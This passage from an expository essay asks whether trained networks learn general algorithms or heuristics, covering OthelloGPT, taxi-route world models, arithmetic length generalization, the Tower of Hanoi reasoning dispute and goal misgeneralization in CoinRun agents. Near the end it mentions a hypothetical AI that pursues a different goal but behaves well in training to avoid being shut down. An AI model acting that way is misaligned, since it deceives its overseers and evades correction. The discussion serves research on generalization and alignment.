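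Later measurements fit that suggestion. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the network's top choice is legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% immediately after a pass. A player who has no legal move must pass, and the list of moves doesn't record this, so the network has to infer whose turn it is. A program that tracked the board exactly would have no difficulty with this, but the network's error rate after a pass is more than twenty times its overall rate.

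Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. Sampling moves from the network's probabilities will therefore produce illegal moves much more often than 0.01% of the time.

### Could the rules be an algorithm?

Some readers of Lin and colleagues' report doubted that a bag of rules and an algorithm are mutually exclusive. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks. If a machine does all the checks at once, they look like unrelated rules, and the loop that generated them is no longer visible. The reader suggested that the network's rules may still amount to an algorithm if a short description generates them all. Complexity theorists impose a similar condition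 when they require one program to print the circuit for every input length.

The patterns for legal moves have a short description. Each consists of a square, a direction and a number of opposing discs that fits on the board. There are 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, for a total of 1,036. But the network has separate neurons for separate squares, so damage to the neurons for one square need not affect another. The rule about A4 is a harder case for the reader's suggestion, because it leaves out a condition that an exact rule would include.

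Another reader argued that an exact method might not fit in the network. Following a game one move at a time can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't work out the current board from the finished board of an earlier move, because the earlier board is finished only after the layers that would need it. Partial rules may therefore be close to the best that a network of this design can do, which would explain why it uses them even though they aren't exact.

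*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as following a two-step procedure: it updates the board, then uses it to find legal moves. This is compatible with the network using a bag of rules, just as GPT-J may follow a short procedure for addition and use a heuristic ensemble for one step.

### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks to give directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from the shortest routes on maps whose street lengths had been randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third learned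 from random walks.

The researchers tested the networks on pairs of starting points and destinations that had not appeared in training. Nearly all the turns were possible, and between 96% and 99% of the complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection from each network's internal numbers more than 90% of the time.

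Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to explain why a high rate of legal next steps is weak evidence that a program has learned the game. The board has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random always makes a legal move when no column is full. No column is full in (1,000/1,001)^7 ≈ 99.3% of possible boards, so the program looks nearly perfect although it has no information about the game.

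They therefore use two tests that look further ahead, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite automata. A driver with a map can forget how the taxi reached an intersection, because only the current intersection and the destination affect which routes remain possible. The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Similarly, the carrying machine writes 5 and carries 1 whether the units are 8 + 7 or 9 + 6, and does the same thing from then on.

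The distinction test checks whether a network tells different places apart. It takes continuations that are possible from one place but not another and checks whether the network accepts them only where they are possible. A network that accepted every continuation everywhere would pass the compression test but fail this one.

The network trained on shortest routes passed the compression test for only 10% of the places tested and identified 20% of the continuations that should have separated two places. For the network trained on altered street lengths, the figures were 5% and 24%. The network trained on random walks identified all of these continuations but passed the compression test only half the time.

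The compression scores call for some caution because they depend on how the researchers set up the test. They sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted a single mismatch as a failure. They also set a threshold of 1% for how likely a turn must be for the network to count as accepting it. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rises to 99%, but it then detects only 11% of the continuations that should separate two places. None of the thresholds they tried gave it high scores on both tests, though one in 10,000 came fairly close, with 79% and 97%.

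### An impossible map and a few detours

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over others like flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the random-walk network made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors in using a correct map can't fully explain the network's mistakes.

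They then replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

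The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 symbols. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would contain at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the network fail. A route-finding program with a map would calculate a new route from wherever the detour led.

### From orbits to forces

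Coverage of unfamiliar inputs is different from transfer to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested transfer with a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits in 10 million solar systems. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, with a fit above 0.9999 out of 1. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

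F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network predicted motion by working out forces, it should have needed little further training to report them. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, but its predictions of the rest were poor.

They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. None resembled Newton's law, and some did not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics.

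The transformer may still have a general method for predicting orbits, even though there is strong evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and anyone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict its future ones without knowing any forces. The five formulas are also hard to interpret, because a formula search returns a formula even when the answers don't follow a simple one.

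In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to the training setup. The earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces. They used idealised orbits around a fixed sun, which are simpler than the original data, but their results show that transformers can avoid the failure.

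Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and transfer in Othello. They took networks that already predicted moves and trained them to output the whole board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict moves, as their original training required.

### Accuracy on a sample and coverage

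The accuracy of a system on sampled inputs is

accuracy = Σ *p*(*x*) *c*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of drawing the input *x*, and *c*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage depends only on *c*. An enormous number of failures can have almost no effect on accuracy if they are all improbable, and changing *p* can change the accuracy of a system that has not itself changed at all.

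This happened when Vafa and colleagues drew their maps. They chose starting points and destinations at random from the whole of Manhattan, instead of in the proportions used for training and testing. The share of valid routes fell from more than 95% to between 65% and 80%, even without detours.

A larger random sample may still miss such failures, but one can search for them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with 24 networks trained on chess games. An opponent played White, always legally, and won if the network replied with an illegal move. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that played the network's own preferred moves won 17% of games, and one that moved at random won 67%. An opponent that chose the move most likely to lead to an illegal reply won 97%. Each of the 24 networks made at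 least one illegal move.

### Rare inputs and varied training

A network that fails only on inputs its users never give it is as useful to them as an algorithm. Nobody drives through a city where three-quarters of the turns are detours, and few chess players look for moves that will confuse a network about the rules. This is a reasonable defence of the taxi network trained on random walks, which still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were detours. It doesn't help the network trained on shortest routes, because drivers often encounter closed roads. The defence also requires knowing what users will do, and a user who wants the network to fail can search for the rare inputs that cause failures, as Balogh and Jelasity did.

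The failures might also disappear with more varied training. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello networks, and the one trained on random games scored 98% or more on both tests. The network trained on championship games passed the compression test for almost no boards. When one move in ten was replaced by a random legal move, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the other network. Random games include many positions that experts would avoid, but the network trained on them also had far more games to learn from, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

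Longer training and different objectives also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues repeated the random-walk experiment but went through the data six times instead of once. With detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary transformer produced 85% valid routes, compared with 74% in the original study. A transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state reached 95%, but its compression score was only 0.71 out of 1. Another of their networks scored 0.32 for compression yet produced 87% valid routes, so the compression test is an imperfect guide to how well a network handles detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training on several future turns at once improves compression in the shortest-route task but slightly worsens distinction.

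The chess results make it doubtful that variety alone is enough. The network that made illegal moves in 67% of games against a random opponent had trained on random games, while one trained on 16 million games between people did so in 11%. The difference may partly reflect how long the games lasted, because these figures count games with illegal moves rather than the moves themselves. Still, training on 10 million random games did not prevent illegal moves against a random opponent, even though that opponent chose its moves in much the same way as the players in the training data.

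## Arithmetic that fails on longer numbers

Balogh and Jelasity had to search for games in which their chess networks made illegal moves. Finding failures in addition takes no search, because every physical adder fails on long enough numbers. A system that gives correct answers only up to some length may be following a general algorithm with too little memory or time, or it may have something closer to a large table that has run out of entries.

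### Three adders

Suppose a woman can reliably add three-digit numbers in her head but loses track of the carries with eight-digit numbers. Given a pencil and blank paper, she gets the eight-digit sums right too, although nobody has taught her anything new.

A 64-bit processor can add two whole numbers in one operation if the total is at most 2^64 − 1 (18,446,744,073,709,551,615). If a program adds 1 to that number, every column carries, the last carry doesn't fit in the 64 bits, and the result is 0. But the processor records that carry in a separate bit. A short program can split long numbers into blocks of 64 bits, add the lowest pair of blocks, and pass the carry on to the next pair. With that program, the same circuit can add numbers of any length that fit in the computer's memory.

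A network trained on sums of up to five digits may get almost all of those right and almost all six-digit sums wrong. The sixth digit already fits in its input, so extra room would not help.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence and performance in speakers of a language, who know more grammar than their memory and attention let them use. Few listeners can follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", but they can match each noun to its verb when the sentence is on paper. The grammar allows one such clause inside another, with no limit on how many. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory and did not change the grammar to exclude such sentences.

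The distinction suggests testing an adder by giving it more memory or time, but no new training or information about the answers, and seeing whether the failure disappears. The woman passes this test and the network fails it. The processor is harder to classify because its circuit needs a loop that somebody has to write. The loop contains no sums, but it is more than extra memory. The circuit alone adds modulo 2^64, and it needs the loop to add numbers of any length.

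### Quus

To say what a system would do with more memory, one seems to need to know which procedure it is following. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this into an objection in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose somebody has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

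All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. When she gives 125 for 58 + 67, a sceptic objects that she always meant quus by "plus" and should have said 5. She may reply that she learned to add by counting, but she has counted only finitely many things, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke was asking what makes it true that a person means one thing and not another, but the puzzle also applies to a device that has handled finitely many sums, and the bound could be a thousand-digit number instead of 57.

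The most obvious reply is that she was adding all along, because she was disposed to say 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke answers that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read them. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, and calling them mistakes assumes that she was trying to add. Imagining her with a bigger brain and a longer life doesn't help, because nobody knows what she would say then, and she might go mad. Stipulating that she would still follow her rule assumes we already know which rule it is.

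Jerry Fodor replied in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that scientists idealise like this all the time. Physicists use the ideal gas law without knowing what would happen if real molecules had the properties it assumes. I think this reply is right but incomplete. An account of column addition describes how one column works and how the carry moves to the next. Short sums support this account well, and longer sums only repeat the step more often.

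Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, whose definition has an extra clause. Kripke objects that we can use simplicity to choose between hypotheses, but not to work out what fact would make one of them true. Simplicity also depends on the language in which the functions are defined, as Kolmogorov complexity does, so quus would be simpler in some languages.

Inspecting the mechanism helps more than either reply suggests. A machine that adds column by column from the right needs only two internal states, for a carry of 0 and a carry of 1. A machine that adds for twenty columns and then prints 5 must also count the columns, and an engineer can look for the counter. If there isn't one, and the machine gets its digits from outside, nothing in its design could make it change its method at the twenty-first column. By a standard theorem, if two finite automata with *m* and *n* states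 give the same output for every input of fewer than *m* + *n* symbols, they agree on all inputs. A mechanism of limited size therefore cannot compute any quus-like rival with a distant enough bound.

We can't tell which events count as malfunctions by inspecting a machine. If a wire will melt after ten million columns, the physics is the same whether we say that the machine adds and then breaks or that it computes a function with a strange bound. Kripke similarly thought that machines malfunction only relative to what their designers intended. A trained network has no designer who chose its procedure. But we can predict its answers without settling what counts as a malfunction, because the prediction has to account for an event like the melting wire under either description.

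### Which tasks extend

Networks sometimes extend what they learn to longer inputs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks. One was counting, in which the network receives 2 and 5 and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a network could count through 100 numbers almost perfectly. Networks also handled longer inputs when they sorted numbers, found the most frequent symbol in a list, or copied a list without repeats. But on ordinary addition, they did no better than chance once the problem was five or more symbols longer than those in training.

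To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also forbids most arithmetic on positions, because position calculations that work for 20 symbols may not work for 50. Counting has a short RASP-L program, but column addition has to match digits by position and work out the carries from right to left, while the network writes its answer from left to right.

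Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. Simplicity here means program length in RASP-L, a language suited to transformers. The conjecture is only about behaviour, and they don't claim that networks contain these programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large untrained transformer mixes many computations together.

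The conjecture did suggest how to make addition easier. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits to show which ones lined up and had the network write the answer backwards, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 with the answer b1a9. When the training sums had more than 40 digits, most networks then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With labels but the usual digit order, networks could add longer random numbers but failed completely on long carries. A rule that checks only a few digits to the right for a carry fits nearly all random sums, and this rule resembles quus. Training on sums with carries of every length removed the rule, and the networks then handled longer sums in the usual order too.

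These results required new training, so they don't show that the original networks had the competence to add. The extension from 40 digits to 50 is also modest, and Zhou and colleagues don't expect perfect answers at unlimited lengths.

Theorists have since asked how long the training examples must be. Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalize to longer inputs once the training length passes some finite threshold, according to Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), whose *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* gives the first estimates of that threshold. In the cases they study, a transformer generalizes when its behaviour on long inputs can be simulated by its behaviour on the shorter ones in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) discusses the stronger requirement of a computable number *N* such that training on inputs of up to *N*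 symbols guarantees correct answers on all longer ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of training text, using longer examples can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than using more of them.

Like the theorem about automata, such results limit the possible rivals in advance. They answer the sceptic only for learners that meet their assumptions, and they don't show that a particular network has learned a general algorithm after ordinary training.

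### A table of counts

Some failures that seem to come from input length have another cause. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to imitate finite automata, including one that tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. An automaton processes 100 symbols in 100 consecutive steps, but the transformers had between 1 and 16 layers.

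Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. They prove that every finite automaton has one. Each symbol changes the state in a known way, so a network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine those pairs, and repeat until one remains, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. To tell whether the number of ones is odd or even, a network can take even fewer steps by counting all the ones at once and checking the total. Both methods are proper algorithms. A table for this task would need 2^100 entries for 100 symbols, and training used at most a million sequences.

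For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. But accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell when the proportion of ones changed, and dropped sharply on longer sequences.

The network probably fails because it counts the ones by a general method and then uses a small table to decide whether the count is odd. When each of 100 symbols is equally likely to be 0 or 1, about 99.8% of sequences contain between 35 and 65 ones, so the network is very rarely trained on a count such as 90. Liu and colleagues confirmed that its accuracy depends on the number of ones. A sequence of 100 symbols with 90 ones requires no more memory or time than one with 50, so a lack of memory or time can't explain the failure.

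When Liu and colleagues had a transformer write down the state after each symbol and pay more attention to recent symbols, it remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with other proportions of ones. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, did too. The shallow shortcut is faster because it handles all the symbols at once.

### A square cut out of the training data

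One can also look for missing entries without using longer numbers. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2, an early language model, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the pairs, it got all the others right.

They then removed a square of 441 pairs, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained the model on the rest. This left more than 95% of the sums, and every number still appeared in some of them. The model answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, which the researchers call a "hole". Holes appeared wherever they put the square, and also in addition modulo 113. A square about half as wide left no hole, because every missing pair had close neighbours in the training data.

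Nothing in the carrying machine would make it fail on 50 + 50 but succeed on 41 + 59. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on nearby cases rather than a rule. They also removed pairs from the training data of small networks like those that learn the Clock. Accuracy on the missing pairs rose late in training but stayed far below accuracy on the training pairs. Such networks therefore succeed on unfamiliar pairs partly because their training pairs are scattered over the whole domain.

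The holes changed shape when the model had to write out the sum digit by digit in a "scratchpad". It then failed on 47 + 48 but not on 42 + 43. The tens column of 47 + 48 requires 4 + 4 + 1, because 7 + 8 carries a 1, and every sum with that step was in the square left out of training. The tens column of 42 + 43 requires only 4 + 4, which the model could learn from other columns.

Hu and colleagues count this as reliance on cases too, but their own definition suggests that it is rule-following. By that definition, a system follows rules if it needs only a finite set of basic steps that a reasonable amount of training can cover. Digit-by-digit addition needs 200 such steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A model that lacks a few of them resembles a child with gaps in her table of one-digit sums. It can't work out a missing entry, but it may still have the loop that applies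 the steps to each digit in turn.

Longer numbers are a better test of the loop. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2, a larger model, on sums of one to five digits. With a scratchpad, it got less than 40% of nine-digit sums right. When they put a short program for addition in the prompt and trained the model to quote each line before carrying it out, accuracy on nine-digit sums rose to 91.1%. With only 100 training examples of this kind, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right.

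The models always chose the right line of the program, and the remaining errors came from occasionally carrying it out wrongly, for instance by removing two digits from the end of a list instead of one. These errors became more common with longer numbers, as one would expect from a system that has the right procedure but executes it imperfectly.

Multiplication showed the same gap on a larger scale. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, and it became nearly perfect on new products of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Scratchpads didn't fix this, and neither did training it for 420,000 steps, far more than it needed to master the smaller products. Its wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only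 on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it without learning to multiply. These results come from models from 2023 and earlier, which wrote little or nothing before answering unless prompted or trained to.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Newer reasoning models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

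Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight to ten disks. Near that point they also started to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Another puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the models scored zero for failing to solve it. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though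 he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the cases with more than twelve disks or more than five pairs. The output limit can't explain the remaining failures, since eight disks need only 255 moves, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much output they have left. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before the end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight disks and found that no answer reached the output limit.

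The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are easy to find online. A model can reproduce a procedure without being able to execute it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one but used a different method to add.

Another possibility is that the models follow the right procedure and sometimes slip. If each step is right with probability *p* and any error is fatal, then the chance of getting *T* steps right is

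P = *p*^*T*.

If a model has the same small chance of error on every move, adding a disk roughly squares its chance of success, because the number of moves roughly doubles. A model that solves eight disks half the time should therefore solve seven about 71% of the time, nine about 25% and ten about 6%, so its accuracy can seem to collapse suddenly even though its error rate per move stays constant.

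*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in a random order to prevent recall, and accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way its model of accumulating errors predicts. But every puzzle had ten disks, so this doesn't show that the error rate is the same for other sizes. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. If a typical failure comes at move 40, a constant error rate would also spoil about four in ten solutions of 31 moves, but the model solved nearly all puzzles of that length. Slips are probably part of the explanation, but they seem to become more frequent as the puzzle gets bigger.

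In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. The length of a single answer therefore can't be the whole cause, but slips on individual moves still could be, because the total number of moves was the same. Longer solutions weren't always harder, though. On solvable river crossings, the model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

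If slips are the problem, catching them should allow much longer solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built from language models, solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Even a 50% chance of doing this requires an average of fewer than one uncorrected error per 1.5 million moves. The result shows what a system designed around the models can do, not what one model can do in a single answer. Still, citing the collapse at eight disks as a general limit on language models would be wrong.

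### More time without more training

Users can apply the test of added time directly to reasoning models by letting the same model write more or less before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) did this for several kinds of arithmetic and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

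| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |

GPT-5 comes close to passing. Its multiplication failures almost disappeared with more time, so it must already have had a method that it couldn't complete in a few steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half of the products wrong, which could mean it had no reliable method, made too many mistakes applying one, or stopped too soon.

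*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model can carry out in one reply, where each step means retrieving a value and combining it with the result so far. Models that didn't write out their reasoning completed only a few. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences this large between models of the same year suggest that such limits are weak evidence about language models in general.

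Developers can also build extra time or memory into a network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat their layers more often for harder problems and do better than ordinary transformers on longer inputs. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports on two kinds of network that have a fixed-size internal memory and were given external tools. They learned the steps of long addition and how to use the tools from worked examples of five-digit addition, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. We have as much reason to credit these networks with a general algorithm for addition as we do the woman with her pencil and paper.

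Ordinary language models had not reached that standard in the latest tests. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding two numbers, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right sum. Most models got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

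The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could write and run a program. Shojaee and colleagues exclude such tools, which is fair because they want to know whether the model itself can carry out the steps. But a user who needs the sum depends on the model and the computer together, just as addition on the processor depends on both its circuit and its loop. The combined system should make different mistakes from the model alone. The computer won't drop a carry in the thousandth column, but the model may copy a digit wrongly into the program or answer without writing one.

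## Game agents that pursue the wrong goal

An adder that fails on long numbers gives wrong sums, but a game-playing program can fail while still playing skilfully. In new situations, it can competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The distinction between lookup tables and algorithms applies here too, because the program could have learned one goal that it applies everywhere, a collection of partial motives, or a store of responses to particular situations.

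The programs in these experiments, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive numerical rewards, and become more likely to repeat whatever led to reward.

### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and a coin sits at the right end. Hitting an obstacle kills the player, and only the coin earns a reward. Software generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

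In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This failure is hard to see from the share of coins collected. In a replication with the same number of training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in their own replication, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

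Slightly more varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Training a lookup table on 2,000 altered levels would add correct entries only for those levels. The agents improved on other levels too, which means that training changed something they use in every level.

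### What a table, an ensemble and a rule predict

Suppose a new level has its coin on a ledge halfway along. A table of situations and actions has no entry for this screen, so the agent falls back on some default response that has nothing to do with coins or with the end of the level. It should wander or get stuck. (A table of every possible screen could produce any behaviour at all, but Harwood's argument from size excludes it.)

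In a heuristic ensemble, the rules might include moving right along clear ground and heading for a nearby coin. The total support for action *a* in situation *s* is

score(*a*, *s*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*s*) *h*ᵢ(*a*, *s*),

where *h*ᵢ is the support that rule *i* gives to the action and *w*ᵢ is how strongly the situation triggers that rule. In training, the rules all favour the same route, so they never conflict. Once the coin moves, they disagree, and the outcome depends on the weights. The agent should play competently but go for the coin in some levels and the far end in others, depending on details such as how close the coin is.

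An agent with a single goal scores every action by how much it advances that goal. It should go for the same target in every level, either the coin or the far end. This consistency makes it rule-like, whether the goal is right or wrong.

The CoinRun agent fits the last description best, though several goals would explain what it did. Its goal might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, or just to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting the character pass through the wall. An agent with the first goal should stop at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

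The same network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor, the part that chooses actions. The critic had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. "One wrong goal" therefore describes the agent's behavior well but leaves out some of what it had learned.

### When a failure involves a goal

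Langosco and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for behaviour that earns little reward and looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like a set of fixed responses. To compare the two explanations, they calculate how probable each makes the agent's path τ:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

The first sum is over possible goals *R*, and the second is over "devices" *d* that each respond to their immediate surroundings in a fixed way. The weights η measure how plausible each goal or device is beforehand.

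They tried this on simulated paths through a grid of 20 × 20 squares. Each goal was a single square, and each device was a tiny lookup table that chose each move based on what was directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. One set of paths went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for better explanations, averaged 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. Another set imitated a program that had memorised one route and moved at random until it crossed it. For these paths, the figures were 72 for the agent explanation and 69 for the device explanation, and the method gave a 6.7% probability that a goal was involved.

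Both kinds of path can miss the intended goal, but only the first counts as goal misgeneralization. Strictly defined, the failure requires a goal that generalizes, because something has to guide the agent's actions consistently in situations it has never encountered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a similar check on trained agents by scoring them on the proxy goal as well as the intended one, since a low score on the intended goal could just mean incompetence. However, Langosco and colleagues' calculation has no category for a heuristic ensemble, so it would have to classify one as an agent or a device, whichever it resembled more.

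Shah and colleagues give an example in which the same agent fails in both ways. In a three-dimensional landscape, it had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it often had an expert partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed just as skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though its inputs included its past rewards, which showed that it was losing points.

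The two failures call for different remedies. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), teaching an agent more about how its world works would probably reduce incompetence, but could worsen goal misgeneralization by making the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

We can't tell from a flawless training record which case holds. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin, one that runs right, and a well-tuned ensemble can all take the same actions and get the same rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training under it may lead to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical pair, in which one AI system does its task as intended and the other has a different goal but behaves well in training because it expects people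 to shut it down otherwise. Harwood's test would not help, because it can only rule out a lookup table.

### Cheese or corner

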